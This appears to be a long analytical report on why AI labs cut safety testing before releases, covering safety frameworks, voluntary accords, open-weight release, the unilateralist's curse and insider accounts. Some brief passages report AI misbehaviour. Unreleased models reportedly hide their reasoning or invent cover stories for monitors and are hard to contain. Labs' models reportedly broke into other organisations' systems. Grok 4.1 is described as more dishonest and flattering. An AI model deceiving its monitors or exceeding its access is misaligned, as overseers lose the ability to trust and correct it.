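Twelve of the twenty companies had published safety frameworks by late 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded these against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%.

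So most signers published a document, which was easy to check, but the documents were weak by the standards of older industries. The 52% figure is also evidence against a strong norm of matching one's peers. Every framework was public, so companies could fairly easily have copied better rules from their competitors, yet even the best company was 17 points short of what copying alone could achieve. Companies may have left out the rules that would cost the most to follow.

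### The criticism of xAI

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. Within days, safety researchers at two of its competitors objected in public. TechCrunch's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry 'reckless' safety culture at Elon Musk's xAI* (2025) quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who called the launch "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major labs. Barak had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor. An adviser to xAI, Dan Hendrycks, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but it hadn't published the results.

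The critics were defending a standard their own industry had recently broken, when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April. They may also have had a commercial motive, because a rival's bad reputation could help their employers. Even so, this was public criticism of a specific release by peers whose opinion other researchers value.

xAI published a card for Grok 4 on 20 August, six weeks after the launch, along with a final version of its safety framework. Its next main models, Grok 4 Fast in September and Grok 4.1 in November, had cards when they launched. The company had started to do what its critics wanted.

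Two other events could explain the change. Just before the launch, an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X, which caused an outcry well beyond the AI community. On 2 August, new duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect under the European Union's AI Act. xAI had agreed days earlier to sign the safety chapter of the code that helps companies comply. Any of the three could have led xAI to publish the card, and the new law is probably the best explanation for why the practice continued.

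Publishing model cards also didn't make the models safer. According to xAI's card, Grok 4.1 was dishonest more often than Grok 4 and more inclined to flatter users, but xAI released it anyway. If peer criticism had an effect, it was mostly on documentation.

Evidence that xAI suffered a lasting penalty is hard to find. In September 2025, the US government made Grok available to federal agencies, and in January 2026 xAI raised $20 billion from investors. Co-founder Igor Babuschkin left in August 2025 to start an investment firm with an interest in AI safety, but he didn't give the criticism as a reason. xAI's standing with safety researchers was already low, and the leaders of other labs continued to treat the company as a peer.

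### The criticism of Google

Google's three-week delay in publishing the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro is a useful comparison because the best-known critics were outsiders. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google told TIME that it had given the UK's AI Security Institute access only after the release. It had called the first release experimental, so the dispute was partly about what counts as a release. Labs can use such labels to weaken a norm without openly rejecting it.

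Like xAI, Google then became more punctual, publishing the model card for Gemini 3 Pro on launch day in November 2025. xAI improved after criticism from rival labs and Google after criticism from politicians and campaigners, so the source of the criticism may not matter much. The European rules also applied to both companies from the same date, which may explain the improvement instead.

A better test would need a lab that faced criticism from peers but no new law or public scandal. Neither case meets that condition, so neither provides the fourth comparison from the first section, in which peers disapprove but the lab loses no sales.

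### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signers as the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI. The accord followed a series of incidents in which labs' models broke into other organisations' systems.

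The companies agreed that developers of frontier models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that they already followed several of these practices.

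The accord creates no legal requirements and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. It therefore relies on a norm to an unusual degree, and it has the weaknesses of the chemical industry's early Responsible Care codes. The outside auditor improves on those codes, but labs would appoint their own, which could encourage the leniency seen at New York's inspection stations.

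The accord doesn't depend on what rivals do, unlike Anthropic's and OpenAI's own policies. The signers wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". A company can't use a careless competitor as an excuse, but it also can't count on others to hold back when it does. The problem that led Anthropic to drop its pause therefore remains. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the accord was only "a start".

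### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signers promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

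OpenAI and Anthropic made these promises in Paris, but two of their main competitors, Google and Meta, did not sign. Neither did the United States or China. If the market account is right and the promises are burdensome, the two labs should soon regret them. That is unlikely, because the phrase "where appropriate" lets each company decide when a test is worth the delay.

### Building norms or replacing enforcement

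Supporters of voluntary pledges can point to laws that grew out of them. GovAI writes that labs' safety frameworks were a foundation for California's and New York's laws on frontier AI and for the EU's AI Act. When OpenAI published its governance framework in May 2026, it explained how its existing practices matched the new legal requirements. A written voluntary rule gives legislators something to copy and shows that at least one company can operate under it, and legislators can then impose it on companies that never agreed to it.

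The opposing view is that pledges give governments a reason not to legislate. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. The 2023 commitments were meant to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. Three years later, the federal government responded to much more serious incidents with another voluntary agreement, which mentions future laws only as a possibility. Trump's adviser David Sacks presented the agreement as evidence that companies were already "accepting responsibility".

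Both can be right about different governments. California, New York and the EU turned voluntary practices into law, while the US federal government has so far used pledges instead. The effect of a pledge seems to depend on whether a legislature is willing to follow it with a law. It is harder to say what the federal government would have done without the accord, because an administration opposed to regulation might have done nothing.

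The labs themselves don't claim that pledges are enough. Anthropic writes that third-party oversight of all frontier developers is probably the best way to put its recommendations into practice. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for labs to act collectively and for government measures "that shift incentives". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Labs would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be or how a lab would pass the check.

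Any agreement that made labs wait for each other might also break antitrust law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that US authorities could treat joint safety work as an illegal restriction of output or exchange of sensitive information. An agreed pause would be especially open to legal challenge, because its purpose is to keep products off the market for a time. Even an unfounded fear of prosecution could deter labs, and Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on this in 2024. Felstead proposes legal protection for joint safety work. Without it, labs are freest to make the promises that restrict their business least, such as publishing documents and holding meetings.

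The accord's requirement for an outside auditor should soon show how much its signers expect of each other. xAI has agreed to the requirement but reported no outside tests before its flagship's release. If xAI doesn't appoint an auditor, the other five signers will have to decide whether to object and whether to do anything more.

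## Open-weight and open-source release

Many people who publish AI models or tools for anyone to download earn little or nothing from them. They have no sales to lose by waiting, so if they release without much testing, fear of losing sales can't be the reason. But they also have no customers to punish them for a harmful product. The externality part of the market explanation therefore predicts carelessness here too, so it helps to know why these developers release and whose disapproval worries them.

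### A volunteer deepfake project

For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed 11 people involved in an open-source tool for making deepfakes, videos that replace one person's likeness with another's. The project had no ties to a company, though it accepted donations. Some interviewees wrote code, helped users or moderated the forums, and some used the tool as a hobby or for paid work. All were men, mostly from the United States and Europe. Widder and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found 96% of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography.

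The project's leaders opposed such uses but thought they could do little about them. They had published the tool under a licence that protects what the free software movement calls Freedom 0, the right to use a program for any purpose. One leader said "we can't do anything about that", despite having helped choose the licence. A moderator thought giving up open source would "kill the project", because the project would get less free help.

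Some participants compared the tool to paint or Photoshop and held only the user responsible for any harm. Many also believed that someone else would build the technology anyway, since the original face-swapping code was already circulating widely. Some described other developers as "competitors" in a race even though they had nothing to sell, so developers can evidently feel they are in a race without a market.

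The leaders considered adding a filter against pornography or a watermark to identify deepfakes. They decided against such restrictions because users could remove them or switch to a copy of the project without its ethical rules. One participant thought restrictions would still stop many people, since only very good programmers could get around them.

The project did have a norm against misuse. Its leaders published a statement on acceptable uses and banned people who asked for help with pornography. But this norm was weaker than the wish to improve the code. One leader sometimes learned from crash reports that people were making pornography with the tool, and overlooked it because the reports helped fix bugs.

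Outside pressure had more effect, though it changed the project's rules and not its software. Google had removed the project from its search results, and GitHub, which hosts its code, had put it behind a login page. A project leader said the public statements were a response to this, and GitHub required a code of conduct before it would remove the login page. The project lost users and reputation rather than sales, so these penalties are close to the fourth comparison, except that platforms imposed them instead of peers.

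Eleven interviews can't represent open-source developers in general. Widder and colleagues also chose the project they studied because it had taken a public stand on ethics, so its members were probably more scrupulous than most.

### GPT-2 and the criticism of caution

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing prose. OpenAI published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion, because people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It did not yet sell access to its models, so no sales depended on the decision.

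According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), no major research organisation was known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons before OpenAI did. Researchers accused OpenAI of a media stunt. Sam Bowman of New York University said the decision slowed research with no real long-term effect on safety, and Anima Anandkumar, who worked at Caltech and Nvidia, thought it was too early to withhold any research. Kristian Hammond of Northwestern University, however, called the decision "amazingly responsible".

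Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described academic language researchers' reaction to OpenAI withholding GPT-2 as "largely (but not exclusively) negative". Howard estimated that another organisation could train a similar model for about $100,000. Withholding GPT-2 would therefore give society a couple of months to prepare, but it would mainly keep the model from small organisations, since a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily afford to train its own.

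Peers criticized OpenAI for delaying the release of GPT-2, so a norm of openness can encourage hasty releases even without commercial pressure. However, many critics thought the danger was small and would have objected to a delay whatever the norm. They may have been right about GPT-2, since OpenAI reported in November 2019 that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

OpenAI kept to its plan despite the criticism. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Some peers followed its example. OpenAI reported in August that Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had adopted similar staged releases. The startup AI21 Labs published only a small version of its own text generator, equivalent in size to the models others had already made public.

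*Addendum*, a post by a developer who had tried to replicate GPT-2, explains the decision to keep the copy private. The copy was much worse than OpenAI's model, but the developer thought publishing it would undermine the case for caution. Discussions with OpenAI and others had led to this decision. So OpenAI's example and some conversation changed the behaviour of several other developers within months, as the norms account predicts.

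OpenAI's restraint with GPT-2 was temporary. By August 2019, it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, and by November other developers had released larger ones. OpenAI still kept to its staged release schedule, to give the community a complete test case. It has since built a business on selling access to models whose weights it keeps private. Withholding weights is now often both cautious and profitable, so a lab's refusal to publish them is weaker evidence of a community norm than it was in 2019.

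### The call for release norms

Developers still disagreed about openness three years later. Meta and the volunteer group EleutherAI favoured broadly open release, OpenAI gave the public access only through its own servers, and Google and DeepMind published only papers about their largest models. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) argued that developers should stop setting release policies independently, because a single unsafe release could harm everyone.

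Liang and colleagues proposed a review board for researchers' requests to access a model. Applicants would submit a plan that covered the risks, and at least three reviewers, one of them from the developer, would assess it. The developer would make the final decision, but the wider community could see when it had gone against the board's recommendation. Liang and colleagues expected norms to emerge from a series of such decisions. The proposal did not cover product launches, where commercial pressure is strongest.

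The board does not seem to have been created. Liang and Bommasani later wrote *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* with Kapoor and 22 others. The paper opens by noting "widespread disagreement" about the effects of open models.

People are still proposing standards in 2026. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls for enforceable rules that allow open release only when the developer can demonstrate that it is safe enough. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) suggests basing the tests on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would need an outside audit, while one well below them would need only a simplified evaluation.

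### How much testing open models get now

Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, and many hobbyists do. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers about 98,000 models on the site and reports a safety risk assessment for only 9.8% of them, while 73% state a licence. The true share with an assessment is probably higher, because the same method found no statement of intended use for any model, which suggests that it misses information outside the fields it checks.

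Popular models have fuller documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found safety-specific fields for 75% and an acceptable-use policy for 21%. But many safety sections described no tests and contained only general warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful content.

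Among the 500 models, popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how much a model's card covered. The developer's identity mattered much more. For example, cards from Meta and Google used more safety-related terms than those for Alibaba's Qwen models. Users don't seem to reward developers for this information, so there is little commercial pressure to provide it. The differences between developers also suggest that each company has its own habits and that developers of open models share no common standard.

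The largest developers report few of the precautions specific to open weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) examined the most-downloaded 2025 model from each of ten leading organisations in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Six of the ten reports mentioned removing harmful material from the training data. Only OpenAI's report, for gpt-oss, described testing how dangerous the model could become if someone modified it. None mentioned a staged release, although OpenAI had promoted the practice with GPT-2. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may take precautions without reporting them.

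OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing and concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than those already available. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and published no comparable evaluations.

Some developers take more precautions even though they have no sales to protect. Swiss public institutions develop Apertus, a family of models with open weights, data and code. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a manual safety evaluation that every release candidate must pass, and early access for independent testers. The team also tests versions of the model without its usual refusals, which could otherwise hide a dangerous ability. The Apertus team and the deepfake project both lacked a strong profit motive, yet they took very different precautions. Their communities'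 norms may explain the difference, though the Swiss team also has public funding and far more staff.

Governments test open models too, but often only after release. In July 2025, CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, published tests of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of the institute's reported results are anonymised. Peers and customers therefore can't tell which developers to penalise for those results.

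Supporters of openness can reply that releasing the weights is a way to improve safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says release lets many more researchers look for vulnerabilities and work on improvements. That is a real benefit, but if they find a serious danger, the developer can't recall the copies.

### Where the market returns

Nine of the ten organisations in Casper and colleagues' sample are companies, so the most widely used open models are a poor example of development without a market. A free model can attract customers to a company's other products. Alibaba sells cloud computing and Nvidia sells chips, and both gain if more people run AI models. OpenAI sells access to its best models, but gpt-oss could attract developers who would otherwise build on a competitor's open model.

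Free models also weaken rivals that charge for theirs. Stanford's research institute HAI calls Chinese open-weight models "unavoidable" in global competition. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a prominent coding leaderboard within a day, according to The Wire China (2026). The next day, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source. Political support may therefore add to the commercial reasons for releasing weights.

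These companies have reason to hurry, since developers who build products on an open model may be reluctant to switch later. The companies also have less reason to worry about harm, because they can't see what people do with copies of the model on their own computers and will seldom have to pay for the damage. Casper and colleagues agree that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for open models. Publishing weights also doesn't end the race the way sharing all research would in Gan's model, since a company can keep its methods secret.

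Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July and announced that it would publish the weights at the end of the month. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) planned to test the model's hacking abilities once the weights were public, on the same basis as other open models. A gap like this between launch and publication could serve as a staged release if testers used it and the company were willing to change its plans.

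### The unilateralist's curse

An unsafe release can also happen without rivalry or a bad norm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which everyone wants what is best for the world and any member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member estimates the value of that step, with some random error. If the step is harmful, most members will probably see this, but one who mistakenly judges it beneficial can still take it.

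Suppose that *N* developers each have a model that would do more harm than good if released, and that each independently has a probability *p* of judging it safe. The probability that at least one of them releases it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of releasing a model, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With 20 developers it is 88%. The developer who releases the model is likely to be the one who most underestimates the danger, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimates the item's value.

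The calculation assumes that the developers' mistakes are independent. If all ten relied on the same flawed test, they would be right or wrong together, and the probability would be only 10%. Real developers share some evidence, so the true probability should lie between the two figures. The curse is most serious for open weights because one release is enough to make the weights public, and nobody can reverse it.

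The curse also partly supports the deepfake developers' belief that someone else would build the technology anyway. If one of the ten developers decides never to release, the probability that someone releases falls only from 65% to 61%. But a developer who concludes that its own release would therefore do little harm becomes more likely to release, and if all ten reason this way, *p* rises for each of them.

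Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. To bring the group's risk back down to the 10% that a single developer would pose, each of the ten would have to reduce its own probability of release to about 1%. They describe several ways to put the principle into practice:

- Developers can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides, as some of the groups that replicated GPT-2 did with OpenAI.
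- A developer can ask what the model's release would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful, and release only if it still looks beneficial. This works without communication but requires an estimate of how many others face the same choice.
- A developer can defer to the group even if it still disagrees, by following existing laws and customs or the result of a majority vote. If a vote is impractical, it can act on its best guess of how the others would vote.

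A majority vote would be very effective in the example, because at least six of the ten developers would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is about 1 in 7,000. American biologists set a precedent for deferring to a group decision in 1974, when they paused work on recombinant DNA until a conference the following year agreed on safety guidelines.

This kind of deference is itself a social norm, since a developer has little reason to hold back unless it expects others to do the same. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a cause of unsafe release separate from both market pressure and community norms, though a norm could remedy it. The curse also describes developers who mean well, and a company that releases weights to take customers from a rival would have no reason to defer to others.

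Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge the objection that dissenters have often been right in the past. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought it would be wrong to do so. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, and that anyone who wants to stop an action should point to a specific harm. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful dissent may be easier to remember than dissent that went badly. They also think scientists now face much less pressure to conform than they once did, which would make the unilateralist's curse more dangerous.

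Deferring to the group also works only if the group is careful. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act may be biased because people who thought the project was a bad idea never developed the ability to carry it out. If academic language researchers had voted on GPT-2 in February 2019, they might well have chosen to release the full model immediately.

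## What people inside AI companies report

People who work at AI companies can describe things that release records don't contain, such as the reasons managers gave for a deadline and what happened to colleagues who objected. But they seldom know why executives chose the deadline, and those who agree to talk may not be typical.

### Interviews with ethics and safety staff

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) is based on interviews with 26 people who worked on making AI products fairer or more accountable at 19 organisations, mostly in the United States. Eleven did this work as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Several companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to launch.

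Most interviewees said their organisations acted only when the press or regulators forced them to. Some staff got others to listen by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, found out. Companies usually judged staff by revenue or clicks, and performance reviews gave little credit for preventing harm. Rakova and colleagues later discussed their early results with 13 groups at a machine-learning conference. Several groups wanted people at many levels of a company to be able to veto an AI system regardless of other considerations.

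For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. They found that product teams were usually friendly but short of time. One interviewee recalled teams saying they had to get to launch, and added that "no one was antagonistic". Leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations, and managers judged teams by targets such as revenue or monthly users.

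One intern's job was to find evidence that a company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down to reduce harm. The intern never saw evidence that strong. The intern also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams. These reorganisations broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on to persuade people.

Objecting was personally risky. An interviewee whom Ali and colleagues call Dave left a company where he had started the work on AI ethics. He realised that he might have to tell a team to cancel a launch, or become a whistleblower, without any protection. Few of the companies had a formal process under which someone else would have decided whether to review a project. At those that did, an assessment at the start of a project could send it to a committee for approval.

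The deadlines and targets support the market account, and the product teams' friendliness suggests that few of them looked down on caution. But the interviewees' companies also treated speed as a virtue. Ali and colleagues mention two official corporate values, Meta's "move fast" and Amazon's "bias for action". A company might adopt such a value because of competition and then keep it out of habit.

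Some product managers may rush releases without overruling anyone, because they don't know of a responsible-AI team to consult. Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about such teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of one at their own company.

These interviews are good evidence that launch dates overrode ethical concerns in some teams, but they can't show how often. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. The interviews may underrepresent both people with the most serious complaints, who may be the least free to talk, and satisfied employees, who have little reason to. Rakova and colleagues interviewed people in late 2019, and both studies are mainly about fairness at large companies, not catastrophic risks at today's labs.

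### Nearly everyone approves of testing

For *New Survey* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts they had selected from labs, universities and civil society whether labs should adopt each of 50 safety practices, and 51 replied. About 98% of respondents agreed that labs should assess a model's risks before releasing it, and as many supported outside audits and red teams. On a scale from −2 to 2, lab staff gave the practices an average score of 1.54, higher than people from civil society (1.36) or academics (1.16).

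Experts inside the labs approved of thorough testing two years before OpenAI's testers complained that they had only days to evaluate o3. It is therefore unlikely that the testing was rushed because the labs didn't know what good practice was.

Notifying other labs before a release came last on the list, and letting researchers from other labs examine a model came third from last, though respondents still favoured both on average. Labs would need to check on each other to enforce a norm, and these practices would let them do that. Testing models as carefully before internal use as before a public release came 45th, and labs have since been lax about this testing.

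Safety researchers may not meet the standards they recommend either. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten papers on making AI systems safe. Nine discussed their own limitations at some length, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red team's test of its main claim. The sample is tiny, and Navaie coded it alone. But research papers aren't sold to customers, so fear of losing sales can't explain why researchers don't seek verification.

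In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI development. It describes every company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. One signer, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Social norms depend partly on this kind of common knowledge.

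Signing the statement carried little risk of conflict with an employer. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios, and the signers included the company's chief scientist. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signers were anonymous in a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) made on 28 July. Some may have wanted privacy, but others may have doubted that their employer's support would last.

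### Whether approval amounts to a norm

If almost every developer approves of thorough testing but most cut it anyway, thorough testing is still a norm by Fehr and Schurtenberger's definition, but it may not be by Bicchieri's. Employees who keep seeing tests cut will stop believing that others follow the standard, and Bicchieri's definition requires that belief.

Fehr and Schurtenberger's formula, in which falling short of the standard costs *γ*(*t\** − *t*)², shows how approval and haste can coexist. If each week of testing that a developer cuts is worth *k*, the most attractive shortfall is

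*t\** − *t* = *k*/(2*γ*)

With *k* = 4 and *γ* = 2, the developer tests for one week less than the standard. If tougher competition doubles *k*, the shortfall doubles to two weeks, even though everyone still approves of the same standard. If colleagues impose a penalty of *f* for each week cut, *k* falls to *k* − *f*, and a large enough penalty eliminates the shortfall.

The survey by Schuett and colleagues measures the standard that experts endorse (*t\**), but not how much they mind falling short of it (*γ*) or what they would do to someone who did (*f*). Approval without enforcement is at best a weak norm, which developers will follow only when rushing would gain them little. To find out how weak it is, researchers would have to ask developers what they would give up to keep to the standard, or watch what happens to those who don't.

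### Staff who fear their own company's models

In May 2024, Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's team on long-term AI dangers and accused the company of neglecting safety culture for "shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI replied that it would accept release delays to meet its safety standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). The company broke up Leike's team and spread its work across other groups.

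Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern that Meta and Google had already been through. Executives support a safety team at first, but its funding shrinks as commercial incentives take over. Some members speak out, and the company dissolves the team, declaring that safety is now everyone's job.

The most recent complaints are about models the labs haven't released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. The models are hard to contain in tests, and some hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can solve these problems, while others want the companies to stop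 training new models.

Employees told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several thought executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model in order to improve security.

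The sources' fear of what executives will do is a prediction, and so far the two companies have held these models back rather than rushing to release them. The sources are anonymous, so readers can't tell how many work on safety or how many come from each company. Their account of the technical problems is more convincing than their account of executives' motives, because they work with the models but can only guess at what executives are thinking.

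Senior people have raised concerns too. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". If senior people are worried and development still continues at nearly full speed, a lack of concern is probably not the main cause.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator.

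OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had committed a "breach of trust" by violating clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) adds that OpenAI claimed to have found a pattern of violations but did not disclose the details.

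The three gave their version in an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, make these points about their cases:

- Korbak tried to follow the company's policies on working with outsiders, which it was still writing during the investigation. He said separately that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR.
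- Wang had permission to see an executive's email for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. Board members and senior executives knew about this work, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

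Balesni has also said that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter asks OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors in the company and to explain clearly how staff may work with them. OpenAI told NPR that it had not abandoned its safety commitment (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

Outsiders can't settle the dispute while OpenAI keeps its evidence private. Any company would punish serious breaches of confidentiality, and the three have an interest in presenting their conduct well. None of them says OpenAI fired them for opposing a particular release, so the case is about outside scrutiny and only indirectly about testing.

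The dismissals may still discourage others, whoever is right. Korbak and colleagues write that if conduct that was normal last month is now a reason for dismissal, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed. A researcher who can't tell whether a frank conversation with an outside evaluator is allowed will probably say less. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing clear rules, without conceding anything about the three cases.

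A similar dispute concerns Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024. Aschenbrenner says he had written a memo about what he saw at the company and refused to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign. Zvi Mowshowitz summarises this account in *OpenAI #8* and warns that it is only one side of the story.

In the public record, staff who object to rushed releases seem to suffer more than those who push for them. Staff describe stalled careers, lost jobs and the fear of both, but neither the interview studies nor the staff who have gone public describe a manager who lost a job for launching too early. When xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the penalty from peers was criticism of the company. The public record may exaggerate this contrast, because a dismissed safety researcher has more reason to talk to reporters than a manager demoted for haste. If the contrast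 is real, sanctions inside companies currently discourage staff from upholding the standard that almost everyone approves of.

### A pledge to stop work together

A researcher who walks out alone will barely slow a lab and may lose their career. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (2026), a post on an online forum, proposes that researchers make a conditional pledge instead. Each would promise to stop advancing AI models for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of every frontier lab sign the same pledge. The labs include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signers could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research.

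A website would verify each signer's employer and keep the names secret until the pledge took effect. Until then, it would publish only the number of signers at each lab, without naming the labs. The post cites the recent moratorium on mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), in which biologists agreed to stop research they had pioneered.

The pledge is a form of conditional cooperation, and its condition is hard to meet. If each of the seven labs independently had an 80% chance of reaching *N*, there would be only a 21% chance that all seven would. Without the two Chinese labs, the chance would be 33%. The true chance could be higher, because researchers might be more willing to sign if they saw the numbers rise at other labs.

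A coordinated stoppage would keep labs from falling behind each other, but its signers could still lose their jobs. Foreign staff on some American work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might also face government scrutiny. The post also says there is probably no risk-free way to verify a work email address.

Nobody has launched the pledge, and its proposer is not in a position to. The first step would be to survey lab staff on which version, if any, they would sign. This would be more informative than existing surveys, which mostly measure what researchers believe. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 73% of AI researchers were substantially or extremely concerned about AI-enabled biological weapons, but that figure doesn't show how many would give up three months' pay over it.

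Such a survey could also separate the two accounts if researchers told some respondents, chosen at random, how many of their peers were willing to sign. This would change respondents' beliefs about their peers but not their pay or employer. Researchers would have to ask about something staff could do alone, such as refusing to work on a release they considered undertested, because those beliefs could otherwise change how likely the stoppage looked.

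### How lower standards come to seem normal

The staff who objected in the accounts so far knew that a standard was slipping. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a case in which people had largely stopped noticing. She called this the normalization of deviance, in which a practice that violates a safety standard comes to seem normal because people repeat it and nothing terrible happens. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, by Emilio Barkett and three colleagues, applies her theory to AI labs.

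Vaughan studied the space shuttle Challenger disaster. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol argued against launching the next morning because cold weather could make the O-ring seals in the booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had openly recorded O-ring damage for years, but the damage looked more acceptable each time a shuttle returned safely. The managers were competent and believed the launch was safe.

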